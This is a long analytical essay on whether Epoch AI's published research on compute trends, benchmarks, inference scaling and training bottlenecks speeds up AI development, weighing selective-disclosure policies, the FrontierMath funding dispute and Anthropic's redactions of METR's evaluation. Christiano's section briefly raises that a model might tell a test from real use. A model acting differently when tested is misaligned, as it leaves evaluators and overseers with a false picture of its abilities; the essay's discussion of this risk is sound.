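OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to much of it, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Epoch's staff admitted that the contract did not stop them from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and that they should have been more open. In *Some lessons from the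 OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, 7vik wrote that some contributors might have refused if they had known, and that OpenAI "could have inadvertently paid people to contribute to capabilities". The complaint was partly about consent, which Epoch could fix by telling contributors who was paying, but the benchmark would still be just as useful to OpenAI.

This route has the least to do with trend data. A chart of past training compute describes what developers have already done, whereas a set of problems is a new tool that Epoch's contributors created. Sevilla's defense that the labs already know most of what Epoch finds is also weakest here, since OpenAI paid for the problems and then commissioned harder ones.

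## Proposals to publish only part of the research

Someone could agree with much of Claybrough's charge and still want Epoch to continue its research but publish less of it. This approach, called selective disclosure, means releasing some findings and omitting, delaying, rewording or privately sharing others, depending on how much harm they are expected to cause. No outside critic is known to have drafted such a policy for Epoch, but people worried about AI risk wrote several for AI research in general, and Epoch's staff had a policy of their own.

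The effect of these rules would have varied by publication. Epoch's compute database mostly consists of numbers that developers had already released, while its 2024 bottleneck study contains original estimates and notes on what might raise each limit.

### Near-total silence

Leake's forum post of May 2024 proposed the strictest rule, that researchers should discuss ideas and results about AI only in private, with trusted people who work on alignment. Leake saw no infrastructure for this, so in practice the post advised researchers to keep their work to themselves.

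Leake argued that the people trying to align superintelligence are in a race with those trying to build it, who are far more numerous and have much more money. Leake therefore wanted researchers to ask whether a result would help alignment more than capabilities, and thought the answer was almost always no. Leake considered even a small net benefit to capabilities a reason not to share the result.

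The rule would apply even to a database of published numbers. Leake argued that whether something is "already out there" is a matter of degree, and that if a ship has 85 percent sailed, nobody should bring it up to 87. A compute database makes published facts more visible by gathering them from hundreds of papers. The rule would more obviously have stopped the bottleneck study.

Leake's test, though, compares only alignment researchers with capabilities researchers. It mostly leaves out the main benefit Epoch claims for its data, which is to inform people outside both groups, such as an official who needs a figure for a compute threshold.

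In the comments, a user called leogao objected that high-level ideas have little value because researchers already have too many of them and don't know which are correct. This should reassure most people who post their thoughts on a forum, but it is less reassuring about Epoch, since a long run of measurements showing that bigger training runs keep producing better results is evidence that one particular idea is correct.

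### A trusted circle

Conjecture, a London alignment start-up, wrote a version that an organization could follow. Under its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), staff mark every project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, private projects are open to chosen groups, and an appointed coordinator has access to everything. Anything that could conceivably advance capabilities starts out secret. All members of a private project and a strong majority of outside advisers must agree before it can be made public. The company was considering Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two well-known alignment researchers, as advisers.

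The lists are short because trust doesn't scale. If each of 30 people has a 95 percent chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is

0.95^30 ≈ 0.21,

and even at 99 percent each it is only 0.74.

By the same arithmetic, the compute trend probably could not have stayed secret for long. Every group able to compile the figures from published papers would have had to hold them back. If there were 20 such groups, each with a 90 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all of them would is about 12 percent. OpenAI had already put its own chart online in 2018. A bottleneck study takes more work to reproduce, so a trusted circle could have kept it secret for longer. But that circle would probably have been limited to safety researchers and their funders, so a utility planning a power line would not have had access to the study.

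A 2019 episode shows how much withholding depends on other people. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, describes OpenAI's "staged release" of the language model GPT-2, in which the company released weaker versions before stronger ones. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate, reproduced the model while OpenAI was still withholding the full version, but decided not to release his copy. He later ran Conjecture and became its infohazard coordinator.

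Conjecture acknowledged in its policy that secrecy has a drawback, because most ideas are "brain food" whose whole value lies in sharing them. The policy also has a rule that would have helped Sevilla in 2022, when he worried that asking an organization about its secret projects might force it to lie. Staff don't volunteer that they are keeping a secret, but if asked directly, they should say that they are following a policy of hiding some things and explain why.

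### Cutting the sensitive part

Authors can also publish a study but remove or reword the part they worry about. According to Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, the journal *Nature* considered redacting parts of a paper in 2012 on how avian flu could spread between mammals. An editor can take the laboratory details out of a paper like that and leave a warning that health officials can still use.

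Deciding what to leave out of a compute database is harder, because every row contains the same kind of information. Epoch could have left out the models whose developers had disclosed nothing, since its estimates for those models add the most to what is public. But those models include GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, which regulators most wanted to know about.

Delaying publication would also cause problems. Suppose Epoch had held back each figure for a year while compute grew fourfold annually. The largest model would then have used four times as much compute as the largest in the database. The 2023 executive order set its threshold at 3.3 times Epoch's upper estimate for GPT-4. An official who applied the same ratio to the published maximum would have set a threshold below the compute of the largest existing model. The official could correct for the delay by extrapolating, but would have to assume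 that the old trend had continued.

The bottleneck study would have been easier to publish in part. Epoch's staff could have published their conclusion that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030 and left out the discussion of new power stations and chip packaging. That would have addressed the worry that the study helps developers plan, but not the worry that it reassures investors, who need only the conclusion.

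Labs have looked at similar schemes for more dangerous material. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, proposes three tiers of disclosure for tests of whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, suggest that labs set up review boards, fill in a questionnaire about catastrophic risk before publishing, and store sensitive findings in private, time-stamped repositories. Researchers could use the stamp to prove later that they had a result first, so they wouldn't have to publish just to get credit. Epoch could have deposited its bottleneck study this way, shown it to grid planners and released it later.

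Wasil and colleagues also point out that a researcher who withholds a finding can still publish it later, but nobody can take back a finding once it is published. This is a good reason to hesitate before publishing research on a pathogen, but a weaker reason to withhold a forecast about 2030, which loses most of its value if it comes out in 2029.

### Epoch's 2022 review

Epoch's own procedure was the loosest of these, because staff published unless somebody gave a good reason not to. Sevilla described it in the thread under the launch post by Sevilla and colleagues:

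1. A staff member announces a plan to publish a paper or blog post, and anyone on the staff can object.
2. The staff discuss the objection. If they conclude that publishing would do harm and that the harm outweighs the benefits, they don't publish.
3. If they can't agree, they take the question to trusted partners and ask for advice.
4. Some of the unpublished work goes out privately, case by case.

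An objection therefore starts a conversation but isn't a veto. Sevilla didn't say who would decide if the advisers also disagreed. That may not have mattered much in an organization whose seven founders had all worked together.

The in-depth discussions Sevilla recalled had changed little, so the decisions to drop projects and edit articles seem to have come earlier, before anyone had formally objected. Stein-Perlman, who had asked about the results, was surprised that the formal procedure began only after a piece was written and dealt with whether to publish it rather than what to change. Sevilla agreed that most such discussions would probably end in edits. He thought his colleagues were generally good at noticing in advance when something might be controversial, or when they could present it in "a less conspicuous framing".

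This limited record could mean that authors were careful enough to leave their colleagues little to object to, or that the colleagues were lenient. Outsiders can't tell which, because nobody has said what the dropped projects were about.

The procedure didn't stop Epoch from publishing the kinds of work that later worried critics. The volunteers had released their compute data, with an interactive tool, before there was an organization to review it, and the database kept growing afterward. Epoch published the November 2022 study of training data with its list of possible ways around a shortage. It also published the 2024 bottleneck study, though the staff may have been using different rules by then.

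Epoch AI now commits to publishing all its research by default and to being transparent about how it reached its conclusions, "so the research community can build upon our work". Epoch is not known to have said publicly whether it still uses the 2022 review. The review is compatible with the new commitment, because a default can have exceptions and the old procedure also started from an intention to publish. The emphasis has changed, however. In 2022, Sevilla answered a question about possible harm by describing the review as a safeguard, but Epoch's current commitments don't mention harm, a right to object, or any past safeguard.

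The best evidence of how Epoch later weighed the benefits and harms of publishing is Sevilla's reply to Claybrough in early 2025. He wrote that Epoch was willing to make some tradeoffs, such as publishing FrontierMath and a paper on distributed training (spreading a training run over several sites), even though both plausibly speed up AI development. This is the calculation from the second step of the old procedure. Epoch counted acceleration as a harm and judged that the benefits of publishing outweighed it. Whether any colleague objected to either project isn't public.

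He also disclosed that Epoch's managers had chosen not to talk publicly about AI risk, partly because they disagreed about it and partly because it might alienate skeptical stakeholders. Epoch also doesn't publish clients' confidential reports, for commercial reasons. So an organization can publish by default and still withhold a good deal for reasons unrelated to information hazards.

### Christiano's argument for sharing more

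Most people who wanted to withhold research feared AI escaping human control. In July 2023 Paul Christiano, who shared that fear, argued that it was a reason to publish. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, tested what language models could do as agents carrying out tasks over many steps. He encouraged the team to share more of its findings, and wrote *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023) at its request.

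Christiano starts by arguing that underestimating AI does damage. A developer who thinks a model is weak will spend too little on guarding it. Even a careful developer may wrongly assume that a model can't tell a test from the real world. Governments react to evidence of dangerous abilities, and unless there is a dramatic accident, somebody has to provide that evidence. Christiano guessed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

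He accepted that the same information would attract investment, but he expected this to matter less. The people who most wanted to build AI quickly were already pushing hard enough to run short of chips and trained staff, so exciting a few more of them would add little. They also knew the models well from using them every day. Published results would mostly teach people outside the field, and governments depend more than investors do on clear public evidence.

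Part of the argument is about timing, and it can be written as a sum. Suppose publication speeds up AI by one day now. Some of the easy improvements are then used up early, so later progress slows and gives back g days. Let a day at that later stage, when there are powerful systems to study and governments are paying attention, be worth v days today. The net gain is

v × g − 1.

Christiano guessed that g was about 0.5 for language model agents and that v was about 2, and often much more. With exactly those values, the result is zero, so the speed-up causes no net loss. He was sympathetic to estimates of g anywhere from 0 to 0.9. With v = 2, that range gives results from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days. He still thought that higher investment was harmful overall, but much less so than people feared. His "wild guess" was that sharing information about capabilities did 5 to 10 times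 more good than harm.

Epoch's benchmark results fit this argument well, but its bottleneck study fits less well. In a footnote, Christiano said he thought g was probably positive for software but well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of computing hardware. If g were −0.5, a day's acceleration now would lose the equivalent of two days. A study that leads someone to build power stations or chip-packaging plants speeds up investment in hardware.

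Christiano's argument also conflicts with the asymmetry that Wasil and colleagues described. They treat withholding as the cautious choice because researchers can still publish later. Christiano denied that there was any default "safe" option, since keeping the public ignorant could itself end in catastrophe. A government that makes a bad decision without the withheld evidence can't always reverse it once the evidence is published. The two sides disagree about which mistake is harder to undo, and for trend data the answer probably depends on whether officials are about to make a decision.

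Christiano called the post neither complete nor convincing, and he expected Yudkowsky to remain opposed, even though people who badly underestimate AI are central to Yudkowsky's own accounts of disaster. When his team, ARC Evals, published a description of its work on GPT-4 and Claude that August, it left out the transcripts, the details of the agents it had built and any detailed discussion of their strengths and weaknesses. Christiano thought the team should eventually become considerably more liberal about publishing such material.

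### Attackers, defenders and utilities

The theory behind these disputes comes largely from computer security, where researchers have long argued over whether to reveal flaws in software. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe compared AI research with computer security in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Revealing a software flaw often favors defenders, because the software's maker can write a patch and send it to every user. They warned that AI researchers can't assume publishing their own results will also favor defenders. The balance between helping attackers and helping defenders depends on whether attackers would have had the knowledge anyway and can use it, and on whether defenders can find an effective fix and spread it.

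By this test, publishing trend data gives attackers fairly little help if the labs already had the figures. The case for publishing is weaker on the defenders' side, because the closest equivalent to a patch is a law or a safety method. Either can take years, while a company can change its spending plans in weeks.

The comparison also depends on dividing readers into two camps, and many of Epoch's readers don't belong to either. A utility that builds a power line because of the bottleneck study is protecting its customers from shortages, which is the kind of preparation Epoch hopes for. The same power line also removes the constraint that would have slowed AI down, so no way of choosing readers could separate the good use from the bad one.

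Nick Bostrom's work on competition fits better, since the risk he describes doesn't require anyone to mean harm. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he thought openness about safety methods and goals was good, but that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the race to build advanced AI, leaving the leader less time to spend on safety. *Racing to the Precipice*, his earlier paper with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, presents a simple mathematical model in which teams can skimp on precautions to finish first, and the danger grows as they learn more about one another's capabilities.

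By this reasoning, Epoch's estimates of how many chips each company has may be the riskiest thing it publishes, because a lab could use them to judge how close its nearest rival is. A lab could learn very little about that from a chart of the whole industry's compute since 1950. But the model doesn't include governments, and the chip estimates could help a government police an agreement to slow down.

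### What Anthropic took out

Readers of any partial publication have to trust whoever made the cuts. An editor worried about acceleration would keep removing the same kind of entry from a compute database, so the omissions wouldn't cancel out the way random errors tend to. Readers who didn't know about the omissions would get the trend wrong, while people with the complete data would go on using it. Disclosure was also a problem with FrontierMath, whose contributors learned late who had funded it.

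A case from November 2026 shows these drawbacks at a much larger scale. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it would give outside evaluators deep access instead of publishing commercially sensitive information, such as information about compute and training. Staff at one of these evaluators, the nonprofit METR (formerly ARC Evals), investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before.

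According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The safety community makes the same argument for withholding research, but Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep information from its rivals. Both motives would lead to the same redactions, so the redactions can't show which one mattered more.

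The redacted report gave the public the main conclusions and part of the reasoning. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the main measurement left in the report was an internal version of Epoch's public capabilities index. The redactions removed METR's reasons for thinking that AI was responsible for most of the continuing speed-up. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, so she used a model to fill the gap. If researchers' labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, then speeding up the discovery of better algorithms by a factor of 2 to 3, with the same computing power, takes the square of that factor in labor, or 4 to 9 times as much. She stressed how uncertain this estimate was.

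The redactions also covered the closest parallel to an Epoch bottleneck study. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis behind this finding. Outsiders therefore can't examine its assumptions and change one, as they can with Epoch's 2024 estimate for power, even though METR's finding matters more for how soon very powerful AI might arrive.

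Rewording can also mislead. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The public sentence was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of the time was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

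METR had one protection that readers of Epoch's edited articles in 2022 lacked. It had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR still found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. But this kind of disclosure takes little effort, and a group like Epoch could do the same by noting at the end of a study that it had left out a section and roughly why.

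About six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists could form their own views and tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. She also wanted companies to learn from each other's safety work, which she said they do mainly through publications because private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially awkward. Publications spread capabilities research just as well, which is a problem for anyone worried about acceleration. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena the rest.

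## Did the leading labs already know what Epoch published?

Anthropic's staff cut material from METR's report because they thought rival developers could learn from it. Sevilla's defense of Epoch, by contrast, assumes that the leading labs already knew most of what Epoch published. Several of Epoch's publications closely resemble something a lab published or built, and comparing the dates tests this claim for AI developers. Investors usually knew less, so the defense would need a separate test for them.

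### How much time a finding saves

The time a lab saves depends on how much it needed the finding and how long it would otherwise have waited for it:

time gained ≈ s × max(0, t_lab − t_pub)

Here t_pub is the date the finding was published, t_lab is the date the lab would have learned it some other way, and s is the share of the lab's progress that depends on knowing it. If a lab works at 95 percent of its possible speed until it has the finding, then s is 5 percent, and the lab loses a twentieth of a month of progress for each month it waits. The "max" keeps the result from going below zero, since a lab that already knew the finding gains nothing.

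Take some invented numbers. If s is 5 percent and the lab would have learned the finding six months later, it gains

0.05 × 6 months = 0.3 months,

or about nine days. Now take a lab that is 18 months behind and would have learned the same thing 18 months after publication. It gains 0.9 months, or about 27 days. If the leader had worked the finding out before Epoch published it, the leader gains nothing and the follower still gains its 27 days.

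Even if Sevilla is right about the leading labs, publishing could still help the companies chasing them. It is less clear whether this would bring forward the most capable AI, because it mostly helps followers reach the leader's current level sooner. It could do so if the leader sees the gap closing and speeds up.

Five percent is probably far too high for a typical Epoch publication. Epoch AI counted 19 research outputs for 2023. If each accounted for 5 percent of a lab's progress that year, one small nonprofit's work would account for 95 percent of it. The formula also overstates a finding's effect by assuming that a lab reads, believes and uses it on the day it comes out.

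### Compute trends, 2018 and 2022

Epoch's best-known chart is the easiest case in which to check what the labs already knew, because OpenAI had published a similar chart almost four years earlier. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the 2018 post usually called "AI and Compute", gave a doubling time of 3.4 months for the largest training runs since 2012, or roughly a tenfold increase every year. Amodei and Hernandez, who wrote the post, used the same two methods as Epoch later did, counting operations where they could and otherwise estimating from the hardware. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, and in most cases they checked with the people who had trained the model.

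OpenAI later added data going back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012. So the broad pattern of slow growth for half a century, then very fast growth, was already public when the volunteers released their paper in February 2022. Sevilla and colleagues thanked Hernandez and Girish Sastry, the lead author of OpenAI's addendum, in their acknowledgments.

The volunteers' new result was that compute had recently been doubling every 5.7 months, more slowly than OpenAI's figure of 3.4 months. Over four years, doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by about 18,000, while doubling every 5.7 months multiplies it by about 340. When the volunteers restricted their data to roughly the period OpenAI had covered, they got 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure. The trend looked steep in 2018 because two of DeepMind's Go-playing programs had used enormous amounts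 of compute for their time, and later models fell below that trend.

OpenAI had trained GPT-3 itself, so it already knew that its largest model was far below its own trend line. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who pointed out that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Lyzhov's article had also made the main point public.

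OpenAI had also measured algorithmic progress. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44 in seven years, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. Epoch's 2022 estimate for computer vision was a doubling every nine months, based on a different method and many more models, so Epoch did add something. But a lab that trains image models learns how well its methods work by using them, and an industry average wouldn't change what it tries next.

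The leading labs knew about both trends before Epoch published them or at about the same time (t_lab − t_pub was negative or close to zero), and s was tiny for everybody. Followers could read OpenAI's posts as easily as Epoch's. Sevilla's claim holds up well for these two trends.

### Inference compute before o1

His claim is harder to judge for a study that Villalobos and Atkinson published in July 2023. They examined how far a developer could make up for a smaller training run by using more compute for inference, that is, each time the finished model answers. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reprints their results. As a rule of thumb, each technique cut either training or inference compute about tenfold and raised the other by somewhat more than tenfold. The range was widest for repeated sampling, where the model produces many answers and something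 picks out a correct one. If answers are easy to check, repeated sampling could replace a thousandfold increase in training compute, but it would take a millionfold increase in inference compute.

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, o1's performance improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking. Much of the industry then began to scale inference.

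Epoch's numbers have held up well. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI risk institute MIRI, compares models on hard science questions. A model trained with a tenth as much compute as another needed 1.6 million thinking tokens to match the score the other reached with about 111,000. That is about 14 times as many tokens, within the range of 10 to 100 times that MIRI attributes to Villalobos and Atkinson, who weren't writing specifically about reasoning models.

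Epoch had described an important tradeoff more than a year before OpenAI began selling o1, which depended on it. OpenAI probably didn't get the idea from Epoch, since most of the techniques in the study came from the labs. DeepMind's AlphaGo was already searching through possible moves during play in 2015. In early 2023, Meta's researchers used a milder version of the trade when they trained their small LLaMA models on extra text so that the models would be cheap to run. The technique closest to o1 is chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning. The study's table lists it without any numbers and doesn't describe how to train a model to reason well, which was the hard part. Sequoia Capital's introduction to an interview with three researchers who worked on o1 mentions the researchers' own discovery of "strong test-time compute scaling laws".

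The dates also limit the possible benefit. Even if nobody at OpenAI had thought about inference until the day the company announced o1, the wait would have been less than 14 months, so the benefit at the invented 5 percent would have been at most about three weeks. OpenAI must have started much earlier to design, train and test the model. The same limit applies to followers, because every other developer learned from the announcement that longer thinking works.

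Epoch AI's later article went further and advised labs on how to divide their compute between training and inference. Suppose a lab uses 1 unit on training and 100 on inference. If it raises training tenfold and cuts inference tenfold, its users notice no difference, and the total falls from 101 units to 20. The most efficient split is therefore somewhere near half and half. This advice is practical and involves large sums, but OpenAI seems to have been following it already. Sam Altman had said that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. A modern model was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, and processing a token takes about three times as much compute in training, so a training run used about as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens. The article begins with this near-equality, calls it an odd coincidence, and then explains why a sensible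 lab would end up there.

### The error in Chinchilla's formula

In April 2024, Epoch's staff publicly identified a mistake in a leading lab's paper that the lab had evidently not noticed.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had used three methods to work out how a developer should divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens. Two of them agreed that about 20 tokens per parameter was best, and the team trained Chinchilla at that ratio. The third, which fit the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to the results of the training runs, gave a different answer. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, wanted to repeat the fit but didn't have DeepMind's data, so they reconstructed it from a chart in DeepMind's paper. They converted the chart into a format that stores every dot as an object with a position and a color. They used the position to work out the model's size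 and training compute, and the color to work out its error to within about 0.01, since the chart's color scale had only 256 shades.

This recovered 245 of more than 400 training runs. They dropped five outliers and fitted the same formula to the other 240.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
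| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

To get advice out of these constants, hold compute fixed at C = 6ND and look for the N and D that make the error smallest. At the best split, moving a little compute from parameters to tokens makes no difference, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

With the new constants and Chinchilla's own compute budget, the formula gives about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, close to Chinchilla's actual 70 billion and 1.4 trillion. DeepMind's constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla was trained on 20, so the published formula didn't match the model it was supposed to justify.

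DeepMind's confidence intervals were also suspiciously narrow. Its team put one of the scaling exponents between 0.454 and 0.455, while Besiroglu and colleagues got an interval about 50 times wider from their 240 runs. Statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so DeepMind's narrower interval would have required about 2,500 times as many runs, or 600,000.

After the first version of the replication came out, one of DeepMind's lead authors explained what had gone wrong. The fitting program adjusts the constants in small steps and stops when a step no longer improves the fit by much. The team had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the program quit before reaching the best fit. It quit early again each time the team re-ran it to measure the uncertainty, so the constants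 barely moved from their starting values and looked far more certain than they were. Rounding added to the error. The paper prints β as 0.28, but the replicators found 0.2849 in comments left in its source files, and at 100 billion tokens the difference shifts the data term by about 13 percent.

If a lab had trusted the faulty formula and trained at 70 tokens per parameter on Chinchilla's budget, the corrected constants imply it could have reached the same error with about 15 percent less compute. That saving equals about six weeks of growth when compute grows fourfold a year, which would make the correction one of the more useful things Epoch has published for developers.

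It is hard to find a lab that made the mistake, though. DeepMind itself had used 20 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues note that researchers at Google and at DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, had already found in their own experiments that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) credits the replication with resolving the disagreement between the three methods, and confirms that DeepMind's original advice was sound. Many developers were also ignoring the ratio by then to make inference cheaper. Meta trained Llama 3, released in the same month as the replication, on 15 trillion tokens, which is over 200 per parameter even for the 70-billion-parameter version.

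Outside researchers who could not afford 400 training runs were the most likely to have relied on the faulty constants. Some had used them to build theories of why scaling works or to calculate how to divide compute between training and inference. A small developer relying on them could have saved some money by learning of the error. DeepMind's staff learned that they had made a mistake. This is an exception to the claim that labs already know what Epoch finds, though the staff had little left to gain from knowing it.

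### A limit at 10^28 FLOP

The paper on distributed training is a more serious test, since Sevilla told Claybrough that it plausibly speeds up AI development. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) asked how large a three-month training run could get before the chips spent too much time waiting for data from one another.

Buying more chips can't shorten every step. The layers of a network have to run in sequence, and so do the batches, which are the groups of tokens a model processes before each update of its parameters. Each layer block needs two matrix multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back. None of them can take less than about 9 microseconds, counting the wait for other chips. Assume a model with 100 blocks, batches of 4 million tokens, and Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. The largest model that fits into three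 months (7.8 million seconds) then has

N ≈ (4 × 10^6 × 7.8 × 10^6) / (4 × 20 × 100 × 9 × 10^-6) ≈ 4.3 × 10^14 parameters,

and training it takes

C ≈ 6 × N × 20N ≈ 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

Under those assumptions, adding more chips can't get a training run past this "latency wall". Well below it, at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, chips begin to sit idle because the network can't move data fast enough. The largest training run at the time was about a hundred times smaller, so at 4.2-fold growth a year, runs would reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in roughly three years.

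Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also found that doubling the batch size doubles the largest possible model and quadruples the compute. Halving the number of layers does the same, which favors wide, shallow models. Better networking hardware would increase the size of a run by at most a factor of 100, and further gains would have to come from algorithms. They released their simulator, which can find the smallest cluster that will train a given model in a given time, and the best way to spread the work over it.

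A lab could use all of this, but the leading labs may already have known it. In their Epoch paper, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph called their questions "unexamined", but they could only have known that about public research. They also complained that the labs' turn toward secrecy had left much of their discussion of algorithms "speculative by necessity". They named batch size as the crucial unknown and said that few researchers had studied it. OpenAI had published a study of it in 2018, and DeepSeek had published a rule for how batches should grow with compute. When they put DeepSeek's rule into their simulator, the point where chips begin to idle moved from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, a result they considered rather optimistic. Still, a lab with better private data on batch sizes would have known far more about its own limits than it could learn from Epoch's paper.

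On the other hand, nobody could test the answer directly in 2024, because that would have taken millions of chips. Even the leading labs had to rely on theory and on extrapolation from smaller runs. Their engineers had probably done some version of the calculation, because a company that orders chips years in advance needs to know whether they will work together. It is unclear whether they had done it as thoroughly as Epoch. If, to use invented numbers again, 1 percent of a leading lab's progress depended on the part it was missing, and the lab would have worked that part out a year later, the paper saved it less than four days. A company planning its first very large cluster, without a team that had built one before, could have saved several times as much.

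### The forest and the trees

In an interview on AXRP, Filan's podcast, Sevilla defended publishing by saying that companies already knew a lot of what Epoch found. A few minutes later he gave the best argument against this defense when he agreed that Epoch might to some extent understand AI trends better than the companies did, much as the forecasters Tetlock studied could match intelligence analysts who had secret data.

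Filan understood Tetlock's research to show that good forecasting depended most on whether someone was trying to be good at it. An analyst has secret information but also has other work to do, and the same could be true of an engineer at an AI company. Sevilla said he would have loved to know more of the details, but that looking at the whole field gave Epoch a "unique vantage point".

The comparison with Tetlock's forecasters is only partly fair to the labs. A lab decides how much compute to put into its next model, and its staff can look that number up, while an intelligence analyst has no say in whether a foreign government falls. Sevilla said earlier in the interview that the models companies were testing internally might be two to four times larger than the ones they had released. At fourfold growth a year, that would put a lab six to twelve months ahead of Epoch's chart for its own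 models. It has no such lead on its rivals' models, so an outsider who compiles data on all the companies can know more about those than any single company does.

Even there, a rival can often find out for itself. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the delay before GPT-5.6 starts to answer grows with the square of the input's length, while Claude 5's delay grows almost in proportion to the length. This suggests a difference in design that the companies may not have wanted to advertise, but any competitor with an account could have timed the responses. That is less true of an estimate that combines satellite images, building permits and chip sales, which takes a team months to produce.

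The more original a publication is, the less likely the labs already knew its findings, and Epoch AI has become more willing to claim originality. In *What is Epoch?*, Sevilla wrote in 2025 that many of its projects "may help advance the state of the art". He mentioned its work on scaling laws and bottlenecks, and said it had investigated inference scaling early. Epoch AI also lists Google among its paying partners. What Google bought isn't public, and companies sometimes pay outsiders to confirm what their own staff have told them, but Google would have had less reason to pay if it already knew everything Epoch could tell it.

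The formula suggests a better defense than the one Sevilla gave. A finding can be completely new to a lab and still save it almost no time if s is small. Examples include the doubling time of compute since the 1950s and an estimate of how many developers a legal threshold will cover, which regulators badly need but engineers can ignore. The defense fails for work that is both new and useful for building models, and the distributed-training paper is the most likely example among the publications compared here.

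### What only the labs' own files could show

Public announcements can only establish the latest date by which a lab knew something. OpenAI knew about inference scaling by September 2024, but its announcement would have looked the same whether it learned this in 2022 or in the week after Epoch's study came out. The labs also publish less than they did in 2018, so their silence about a topic is weak evidence that they haven't studied it.

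Internal documents from the labs would help answer this question. OpenAI's first proposal for the project that became o1 would be dated and might list references. A lab's compute forecasts from 2021 would show whether its planners had noticed that the 2018 trend had broken. Engineers at the leading labs must have written something about how far their clusters could grow before chips began to idle, and comparing it with Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's paper would show who estimated the limit first and whose estimate was more accurate. No lab is known to have published any of these documents.

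Documents would settle t_lab better than they would settle s. Staff at a lab might read an Epoch paper, cite it in a memo, and then do what they had already planned. Or they might never mention the paper, even though seeing one of its charts online had convinced a manager to approve a larger run. Even a memo that credited Epoch with changing a decision wouldn't show how long the lab would have taken to make the same change without Epoch.

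## How governments and investors have used the data

The leading labs could compile many of Epoch's figures themselves, but most governments and investors could not. Any large effect of publishing the data, good or bad, has therefore probably come through governments and investors. Sevilla hopes the data helps officials write better rules. Claybrough feared it would help investors put more money into AI and so speed up its development.

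Both claims require evidence that the data changed a decision. A report that cites Epoch shows only that somebody who worked on it had seen the data. A consultation is better evidence, because an official or fund manager who asks for advice presumably means to use it. But proving that the data changed a decision would also require knowing what that person would have done without it.

### Two compute thresholds

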